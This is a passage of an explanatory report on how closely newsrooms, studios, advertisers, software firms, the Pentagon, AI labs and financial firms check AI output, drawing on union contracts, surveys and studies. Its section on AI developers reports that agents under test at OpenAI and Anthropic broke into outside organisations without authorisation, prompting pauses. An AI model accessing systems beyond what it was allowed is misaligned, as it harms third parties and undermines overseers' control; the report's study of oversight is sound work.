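Netflix reviews a plan before the AI has produced anything, which is earlier than an editor's check and suits the problems Netflix is worried about. An editor can find a wrong date by reading the article, but nobody can tell from a finished scene whether a tool kept a copy of the unreleased script or whether an actor agreed to the use of his face. By the time the scene is ready, any leak has already happened and the production has spent the money. However, Netflix depends on producers and their suppliers to declare what they are doing, and a plan may change after Netflix has approved it.

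The condition about temporary material means that producers have to ask to use AI in finished programmes, not that they can't use it. In July 2026 Netflix told shareholders that productions had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles that year (Washenko, 2026, *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year*). Most of this work took place in post-production, according to Digital Trends' *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles*. *The American Experiment*, a documentary series, contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said took half the time and money that other methods would have needed.

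The figure of 300 titles shows how common AI has become at Netflix, but not how strictly the company supervises it. Judging that would require knowing how many producers asked permission first, how often Netflix refused, and whether anyone compared the finished scenes with the approved plans. Documentaries deserve particular care because viewers might mistake an invented street scene from 1970 for archive footage, though they would not make that mistake with a battle from before the invention of film.

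### Consent and pay in Hollywood's union agreements

Studios in the United States also have to follow their union agreements. Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ratified a new agreement in April 2026 with 90% of the vote (WGA, 2026). It runs until May 2030 and keeps the AI terms that the writers won in 2023 after a long strike.

Under these terms, AI is not a writer and cannot produce "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns pay and screen credit. If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to improve it, the studio must tell her where the text came from. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the studio cannot pay her the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer. The studio may still ask her to work from the AI draft, as Mondaq's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* points out, but this saves it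 much less money.

A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. Studios' duty to disclose AI-generated material extends to notes on a script, according to WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 agreement adds a requirement that studios notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. These terms protect writers' pay, credit and choice of tools, but they don't require anyone to check whether an AI-assisted script is accurate or good.

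Actors have more to lose, because AI can imitate them as individuals. Screen Daily reports that members of their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a four-year agreement with 91.4% of the vote. The agreement distinguishes between a digital replica, which copies a particular actor, and a "synthetic", an AI-made figure that looks like a real person but not like any identifiable actor.

Consent is the main safeguard for replicas of actors, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains how the deal closes several gaps in the consent rules. A producer may use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again if the change stays within the script. The deal limits "script" to one the actor received by the last day she performed the scene, so lines rewritten months later do not count. Producers will also need consent before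 using a replica to dub an actor into another language, but only for films and programmes that start shooting in July 2027 or later.

Other safeguards are weaker. Before asking to scan an actor, a producer must have a business reason it can state, but it does not have to volunteer that reason. An actor who needs the job may be afraid to ask, in which case the rule is likely to be weaker in practice than on paper.

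A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role must notify SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and negotiate. It must show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" over both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The contract does not define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will themselves deter producers.

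This gives the union advance notice of a particular use of AI and a way to make that use expensive. Few outside bodies in the sectors described so far have both. But the union looks after its members' work, so it has no reason to object to a synthetic performer that misleads the audience if the producer has settled pay.

### Why copyright rewards human work

American copyright law gives studios a reason besides catching errors to keep people involved, because it protects only works by human authors. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. If AI generated a studio's new cartoon hero and no person contributed enough to the design, the studio might be unable to stop others from printing it on T-shirts.

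To qualify for US copyright, the human contribution has to be creative, and choosing from a machine's suggestions may not be enough. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not exclude the parts that AI had generated. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not generally give a person enough control over the result. It accepts that people can hold copyright in what they add or change themselves, and in their creative selection and arrangement of AI material.

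AI-assisted work can have human oversight without a human owner, or the reverse. A fact-checker who verifies every sentence of an AI-written article protects its readers but does not become its author. A designer who repaints half of an AI image may own her half even if nobody checked the image for anything. A studio that cares mainly about ownership will want people to shape the work, while a newspaper that cares about accuracy needs people to verify it.

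Copyright law encourages better records. Applicants for copyright registration must identify AI-generated parts that are more than trivial, so a studio that has kept its drafts can show what its staff contributed. The law also makes studios wary of letting screenwriters use AI. According to Mondaq, text a screenwriter produces with AI should count as her literary material under the union agreement, but the union and the studios cannot decide what copyright protects. A studio could therefore owe her the full fee for pages that others are free to copy, which gives it a good reason to refuse consent for her to use AI.

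### Brand and taste in advertising

Advertisers in the United States have a separate agreement with the actors' union. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), if a commercial combines a synthetic performer with at least one human lead, the producer must pay one and a half session fees plus contributions to the union's pension and health plans. If a commercial uses an actor's digital replica, she gets the same usage fees as if she had performed in person. These payment rules make AI less attractive as a way to save money, but they do not require anyone to review the advert.

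The British advertising code, much like a newsroom's rules on truth, requires advertisers to hold evidence for factual claims before they publish, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Television adverts usually also pass through Clearcast, which checks them for the broadcasters before they air. A company's own social media posts normally have no such outside check, so the marketing team's review may be the only one.

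Reading Room, a British digital agency, asked 75 senior marketing leaders at UK organisations with revenue above £30 million how often they review AI outputs before using them. About 20 of them (27%) said they always do, and about 9 (12%) said they rarely or almost never do (Salivio, 2026). The other 61% fall somewhere in between, so the article's headline, *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds*, overstates the result.

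The sample of 75 is small, so even if Reading Room had picked the leaders at random, the true share that always reviews could be between about 18% and 38%. The leaders also described their own organisations and may not know what junior staff do when busy. Reading Room employs an "AI Enablement Lead" and stands to gain if companies believe they need help with AI.

The survey also does not show which outputs went unreviewed. An unreviewed claim about a medicine could do harm that ten unreviewed slogans for an internal meeting would not. Only 4% of the leaders said that all their AI programmes had moved beyond the pilot stage, so some of the unreviewed material may never have reached a customer. A leader who answers "always" may mean anything from a careful check of each claim to a glance at the layout. The result is still worrying for material that is published, because the harm from a false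 public claim can far outweigh the time saved by skipping review.

Taste is harder to check than facts, because there is no source to compare an advert with. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas advert after viewers mocked it as creepy and joyless. The production company said that up to ten specialists had worked on it for seven weeks and generated thousands of takes. Few AI outputs get that much human attention, but people who have spent seven weeks on a film are poor judges of how it looks to a stranger. Showing it to strangers before the launch would have been a form of verification, because their reactions would have provided an outside standard.

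Another problem, according to Reading Room's Amanda Falshaw, is that AI-written marketing has started to sound the same. An editor who approves posts one at a time will hardly notice this, since each post may be good on its own. The editor would have to read a month's posts together, preferably alongside a competitor's. Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic oversight, and reading a sample of posts is enough to do it.

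### Lax, or strict about something else?

Creative organisations are strict about different things, and a check designed for one kind of error can miss another. A lawyer looking only for copyright problems could have cleared the summer reading list, because an invented novel infringes nobody's copyright. A newspaper's fact-checker would find nothing false in a film scene that uses an actor's face without his consent.

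Oversight can most fairly be called lax where an organisation misses the errors it most needs to catch. That applies to many small newspapers, because their editors' main job is to protect accuracy, and researchers found false claims in four out of ten of the AI articles they examined. The criticism would be unfair to Hollywood's written rules, which require consent and notice before a producer acts, and the unions can enforce their part of those rules. Whether producers always declare their use of AI is much less certain. Marketing is the hardest to judge, because the best available figure is based on self-reports from 75 managers.

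## How closely do software companies and other businesses check AI agents?

Software companies keep much clearer records of human checks than marketing teams do. When a programmer changes shared code, the system that stores it usually logs who made the change, who approved it and when. Researchers can therefore count how often people check AI-written code instead of asking managers to estimate it.

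### Code review and permission settings

A programmer normally works on a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add her changes to the shared version. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the changes, comments on them, and approves them or sends them back. She merges the changes only after her colleague approves them. Where a company requires this, code review is a form of prior approval, because the changes wait if the reviewer does nothing.

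AI agents also need checks before they submit their work, because they can change files and run commands along the way. An agent fixing a faulty login page may search the files, edit several of them, install a software package and run the tests before anyone sees a pull request. Permission settings determine which of these steps it can take without a person's approval.

| Setting | What the agent does without asking | The programmer's position |
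|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Nothing, or only harmless steps such as reading files | In the loop for every step |
| Approve some kinds of action | Steps she has allowed in advance, such as running tests | In the loop for the rest |
| Auto-approve | Everything its access allows | On the loop if she watches, out of the loop if she leaves |

Permission prompts and code review catch different mistakes. A programmer who approves each step can stop an agent from deleting a customer database, while a review of the finished pull request comes too late to prevent it. But the programmer sees the code in fragments and may never consider whether it works as a whole, so she may miss a flaw in the new login code that a reviewer could spot.

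The prompts can also tire people. A repair with 60 steps produces 60 requests, nearly all harmless, and a programmer may soon click "yes" without reading. A company can rely less on these approvals by giving the agent only a test copy of the database.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most detailed figures on how people use these settings. The company makes Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

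More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop.

The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence that users are vigilant. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had got enough help. Beginners who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start than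 those who gave up after ten.

How long the agent works also affects whether anyone watches. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a programmer can easily follow. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a later analysis, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so watching everything would take up half a programmer's working week.

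The company also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is tedious. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

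Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few per cent. This breakdown does not measure how closely people in each field check agents. It also gives extra weight to programming because it counts actions, and one programming task can involve dozens of small edits.

In the sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably below 73%. But customers may also review some work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

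Anthropic uses this evidence to argue against laws requiring people to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents, so it gains from looser rules. Its argument is still reasonable for programming, where a team can test and review the code before release. Anthropic accepts that the shift away from approving every action may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

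### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

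The company reached its target in the tenth month. The table shows what happened to review on the way.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment in review | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

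The developers each wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so its results are probably an upper bound for other firms.

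The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds, although their share of the total fell. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which means the number of these pull requests grew about nine times.

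Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. These approvals were not necessarily careless, because a colleague who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong has little to write. But with twice as many changes to read, it is more likely that some approvals were a formality. The company could have checked by planting known errors, as airport X-ray software does.

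Reviewers checked AI-written code. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval, without human review.

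Less human review did not lead to an obvious collapse in quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the share of unmerged pull requests rose by two-thirds. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it rises when reviewers become lenient. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are more informative, and their share of pull requests fell slightly.

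Even so, developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that works today may be hard to modify later. The share of changes that were reverted also fell partly because the total number of changes grew so fast. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and long-term upkeep. They recommend that companies set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

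### Much more code, a few more releases

Review may be one reason why much more code has led to only a little more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public data on more than 100,000 developers using GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's records of when those developers started using AI tools. It compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier.

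The study covered three generations of tools, from software that completes a line as the programmer types to agents that take on a task alone. Among developers who had adopted all three, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the expected level, commits (saved bundles of changes) to 2.8 times and pull requests to 2.5 times. Releases, the versions published for users, rose to only 1.3 times the expected level.

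Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI output is of limited use without matching human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two; a value below 1 means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version that weights AI output (A) and human effort (H) equally, final output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, doubling A while H stays the same raises final output by 21%, and even an infinite A would raise it by only 26%.

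The model fits the pattern, but it cannot show how much of the delay comes from review, because people also have to test the product, decide which features to include and write instructions before a release. Developers may also have used AI for experiments they never meant to publish. The paper has not gone through peer review. Still, review can become a bottleneck. At the company with the doubled target, changes waited longer once people began reading them, and management responded partly by sending fewer of them to human reviewers.

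### One engineer and a million lines

A rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, went much further in this direction. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors that had caused crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that the job would take a small team a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code over 11 days in May 2026.

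At its fastest, Claude produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute, faster than any engineer could read them. An engineer reviewing carefully at a brisk 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to check a million lines, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner had AI do most of the code review. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. For example, they found code that looked plausible and had passed the compiler's checks but would have released the same piece of memory twice. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and much of the remaining time went into making it work.

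For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the workflows and read their output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions that had produced the faulty code instead of fixing the code by hand. He was on the loop for individual changes and had full authority to stop or redirect the work. He also knew Bun unusually well because he had written its first version.

The project had two advantages that most new software lacks. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that worked unchanged in the new language. The old version also showed how the new one should behave. An agent building a new payroll system would have neither, and a person would have to decide what counts as correct before any test could help.

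Sumner wrote in July that Claude Code had used the new version since 17 June, and that it started faster on Linux but barely anyone had otherwise noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, while the latest official release was still 1.3.14. This supports the claim that the port was in use, but does not show that it is free of rare crashes or security flaws. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the experiment's success. Because the reviewers were all copies of Claude, they may share blind spots that a second engineer would not have.

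### The Pentagon's rule for AI-written code

Armed forces and software companies supervise AI in very different work, but both write code, which allows the closest like-for-like comparison between sectors. The Pentagon's rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. (The Trump administration uses that name for the Department of Defense.)

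The Pentagon's instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", a term programmers normally use for outside data that a program should not trust until it has checked it. Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) takes this to suggest staff could be "on the hook" if something goes badly wrong.

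All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Before developers add it to a codebase, a person or tool must check it for problems such as security weaknesses, logical errors, subtle bugs and licensing issues. The text requires human review and approval only for AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.

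If an agent is working on a Pentagon program that plans aircraft maintenance, a person must approve any change to the rule that grounds a plane with a worn engine part. A change that makes a menu easier to read might go through on automated checks alone, if the part of the Pentagon responsible for the program judges the risk to be low.

The rule is therefore closer to commercial practice than the phrase "unverified input" suggests. It also leaves room for interpretation, because each part of the department designs its own risk-based review and a change to an apparently harmless function can affect a critical one. Software in basic research, applied research and prototyping is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and units can apply for other exceptions.

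| Measure | The company with the doubled target (practice) | Bun (practice) | Pentagon instruction (rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share checked | A person reviewed 68% of pull requests, AI 84% | AI reviewed every line; one engineer read some of the output | Review of all AI code; a person for critical changes |
| Depth | Written human comments on 21% | At least two AI reviewers per task and about a million automated checks | Review for a list of faults, plus security testing |
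| Timing | Normally before merging | Before the agents saved each change | Before the code enters the codebase |
| Authority | Reviewers could hold up a change, but some changes bypassed them | The engineer could stop or redirect all work | A critical change needs a person's approval |

On paper, the Pentagon is stricter about changes that affect security, because a person must review all of them. The 32% of the company's pull requests that had no human review may have included some of these changes, but its published figures do not separate them. The Pentagon also requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software, so that if a model turns out to make a certain mistake, investigators can look for it elsewhere.

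It is unknown whether Pentagon developers follow the instruction, but one Navy research centre reports strict checks. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the Dahlgren Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, said that developers have the final say and that teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*.

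Dahlgren's 70% rejection rate does not necessarily mean that it checks AI work more strictly than a company that merges 85% of its pull requests. Programmers usually discard or correct a good deal of AI code before opening a pull request, and the merge rate does not count those rejections. The 70% rate might also mean that Dahlgren's model is poor at its specialised work. Mrozowski gave the figure to a journalist, without published data to support it.

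### How AI developers supervise their own agents

AI companies also use their models to build new ones. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has since become the bottleneck there.

Anthropic's employees also intervened less in Claude Code sessions between August and December 2025, going from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude itself. Like a low override rate, the fall in interventions could reflect either a better agent or less attentive staff.

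In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does and how much people still direct. At the level it calls AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that 26% of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The two percentages measure different things. Claude can write all the code for a project without leading it, for example when a researcher designs the experiment and decides how to interpret it. The index also gives little information about how strict the oversight is, because "under human supervision" could mean that a researcher reads every result or checks in once a day. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. An outside auditor could test the ratings by scoring a sample of projects without knowing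 the model's answers.

Supervision became more urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In both cases, people had authorised the tests but not the break-ins.

Both companies responded mainly by stopping work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside parties and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

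In late September, after disclosing further unauthorised activity by its agents, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A pause stops harmless work along with dangerous work, and it comes after the damage. It gives a company time to build better checks but does not itself improve them. Keeping a pause going is also expensive for a company under pressure from competitors, and the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

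In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators would be more independent than staff whose own project is at stake. How much they add to oversight will depend on whether they can see the agents' records without asking first, and whether they can stop a training run or only report on it.

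### Chatbots that speak for a company

Programmers can often detect bad code by running it, but customers usually cannot tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong, because they asked about something they did not know. In November 2022, for example, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

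Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part against another. Air Canada had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

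The sum was small, and the decision does not bind other courts. But its reasoning gives companies a motive to check what their chatbots tell customers, because thousands may get the same wrong answer. The reasoning applies whether or not a chatbot uses modern AI, and Moffatt's conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released.

Companies seldom have staff approve each reply from a customer service chatbot, since customers expect an answer within seconds. They let the chatbot reply on its own and pass some conversations to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting more staff so that customers could always reach a person.

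A right to ask for a person helps customers who are confused, angry or stuck in a loop of useless replies. It would not have helped Moffatt, because he had received a clear answer and had no reason to doubt it. To catch such errors, a company has to send questions on certain subjects to a person whether or not the customer asks, especially those where a reply could commit the company to paying money.

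Having employees check only the chats about refunds or special fares need not be expensive. Suppose a company has 10,000 chats a day and 3% concern these topics. At five minutes each, checking those 300 would take 25 hours a day, the work of about three full-time people. Checking all 10,000 would take 833 hours. The company would still have to make sure that its software recognises a refund question when a grieving customer does not use the word "refund".

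## Do surveys show that high-stakes sectors check AI more?

Surveys give little sign that staff check AI output more where an error could do more harm, although the amount they check differs widely between organisations. Many surveys measure something other than checking, such as whether a company has a policy or how widely it uses AI agents.

### How much output organisations review

The most direct comparison comes from *The state of AI*, a March 2025 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, which surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all its output before use, for example by reading a chatbot's reply before the customer saw it. About as many said employees checked 20% or less of the output.

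In McKinsey's survey, people in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than those in other industries to say that their organisations reviewed all AI output. Lawyers do face high stakes, since courts can fine them for citing invented cases. But McKinsey did not single out healthcare or finance, where errors can do at least as much harm. Law firms and consultancies may review more because they sell documents under their own names and so are used to reading drafts closely.

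Differences in the mix of tasks could also produce such a gap. Suppose a law firm and a retailer both review every AI-written letter to a customer and 20% of AI-written internal notes. If letters make up 80% of the law firm's AI output and 10% of the retailer's, the law firm reviews 84% of its output and the retailer 28%, even though they are equally strict with each kind of document.

Some of the industry groups were small. McKinsey's *Gen AI’s broad reach*, which draws on the same survey, lists 113 respondents in healthcare, a group that includes drug and medical device makers. Even if McKinsey had picked them at random, a result of 27% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

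### Why a maturity score does not measure checking

McKinsey's 2026 surveys are more recent but cover other questions. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that people in technology, media and telecommunications were the most likely to say their organisations were scaling up AI agents. Scaling up agents does not necessarily mean checking them less. At the software company that doubled its output while relying heavily on AI, people still reviewed 68% of pull requests. The industry figures are rough, since only 44 respondents worked in insurance and 52 for hospitals and other healthcare providers or payers.

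Tinkoff and colleagues also asked whether organisations had determined how and when AI output needs a human in the loop. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had decided that only one output in a hundred needs review.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scored about 500 organisations on how developed their "responsible AI" practices were. The score covers strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on agents. The average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 on a four-level scale. Technology, media and telecommunications companies and financial firms scored highest.

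A company can raise such a score by writing a strategy, improving its data and putting an executive in charge of responsible AI, without anyone reading more output. Organisations with clear ownership averaged 2.6, and those without it averaged 1.8. Better monitoring might give a company good reason to drop some approvals, so its score could rise while the share of outputs it checks falls. A small law firm might score poorly because it hasn't documented its process, even if a partner reads every AI draft.

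### How often AI decides alone in British finance

Two British financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, ask firms more precisely what AI is allowed to decide. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but fully autonomous decisions in only 2%.

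People do not necessarily check every decision in the other 98%. The regulators classed some uses as semi-autonomous, where the system makes a range of decisions itself and people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. The checks may also lack depth, since 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built some of it. Reviewers at these firms may not know when to overrule a system, even if they have full authority to do so.

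The regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions. Firms were willing to use agents for coding and internal productivity, but fewer than 10% used or planned to use them to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

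This is some of the best survey evidence that firms are more cautious with AI where mistakes would do the most harm. But it compares tasks within finance, so it cannot show whether banks check AI more than newspapers or software companies do.

The regulators counted uses of AI in 2024 and firms in 2026, so the 2% in both editions doesn't show a stable trend. If one of a firm's 50 uses is fully autonomous, that is 2% of its uses by the 2024 method, but the whole firm counts by the 2026 method. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded in 2026 but most detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. If the figure on broad autonomy is one of those findings, 2% means about two firms.

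Another survey had very different results. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording. An agent that sorts emails without asking for approval has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad autonomy.

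### What interviews add

Companies can mean different things by "human in the loop". IMA India, a business research group, interviewed leaders at ten organisations in finance, pharmaceuticals, logistics, media and agrochemicals. Some used the term for a person who reviews every output, and others for a person who is nominally available but rarely called on. IMA India concludes that this makes comparisons between firms unreliable.

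One of the ten, HSBC India, is comfortable with fully automating established uses such as fraud detection, but its policy requires a person to review all generative AI output. A British bank with the same policy could truthfully tell McKinsey, which asked only about generative AI, that it reviews all output, and truthfully tell the Bank of England that its fraud detection is fully autonomous.

All ten organisations expected routine human review to decrease over time. For example, a healthcare and consumer products company planned to review everything only until its staff felt more confident and the process was more stable. A survey therefore measures each organisation's review at only one point in this expected decline, and a sector that adopted AI late may look strict mainly because it has just started.

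Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, recorded more detail. They interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use, for around 45 minutes each, and drew a diagram of each workflow with them. They had expected three kinds of human oversight but found four, which they ranked from least to most strict:

| Level | What happens to the AI's output |
|---|---|
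| Autonomous AI | It is final |
| Conditionally autonomous AI | It is final in some cases; a person decides the rest |
| Human-approved AI | It becomes final only after a person approves it |
| Human-led with AI assistance | A person may use it as part of a larger piece of work |

The ranking shows who determines the result, but not how well anyone checks it. A reporter who pastes an AI-written paragraph into her own article falls at the strictest level, even if she does not check the paragraph.

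The diagrams can still show gaps that a percentage would hide. In a hypothetical example from Jorgensen and colleagues, a social media platform automatically removes a post if its AI is confident enough that the post breaks the rules. A moderator reviews less certain cases, and a second moderator must agree before the platform removes any of those posts. The platform can therefore remove a post after two human checks or none.

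Jorgensen and colleagues also separately rated the rules around each system, on a scale from one developer's habits to regulation. This is useful because a heavily regulated system may still run without anyone approving its output. But 20 systems are too few to rank sectors, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal networks. They sent more than 80 invitations, and organisations with poor oversight had reason to decline.

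For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners who build software with generative AI or build AI into their products. They argue that an organisation's maturity should be rated on eight separate scales, including one for human oversight, rather than on a single scale. In their model, safeguards should fit the authority that the AI has, so a higher level is not always better.

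A software architect working on driver assistance, for example, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. A car would have to drive non-stop for over 11,000 years to cover that time, so nobody could confirm the target by watching the system drive. The company needs evidence from engineering and testing, most of which a survey about human review would miss.

The 18 participants included one architect in defence surveillance and one design owner at a renewable energy provider. With only one person from each field, a difference between them could be due to their employers or their own views as easily as their industries.

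### What workers say they do

Surveys of workers don't rely on managers' accounts, but they have other problems. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed Americans in December 2025. It reported that 40% review AI output every time, 25% most of the time, and 35% rarely or only occasionally. The 35% appears to combine people who usually trust the output as it is (18%) with people who check only when something seems off (17%).

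Only 40% of the sample said they had used AI tools for work, and it is unclear whether everyone answered this question or only those users. If everyone did, most answers were hypothetical. If only the users did, the 35% amounts to about 14% of all workers, although Resume Now presents it as "more than 1 in 3 workers". Resume Now also did not break the figures down by sector, so they cannot show whether nurses check more than salespeople.

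The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, cites research by the consulting firm KPMG in which 58% of workers had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. This sounds worse than Resume Now's result but may not conflict with it, because KPMG's figure seems to include people who did this once, whereas Resume Now asked about habits.

### Who answers, and who is missing

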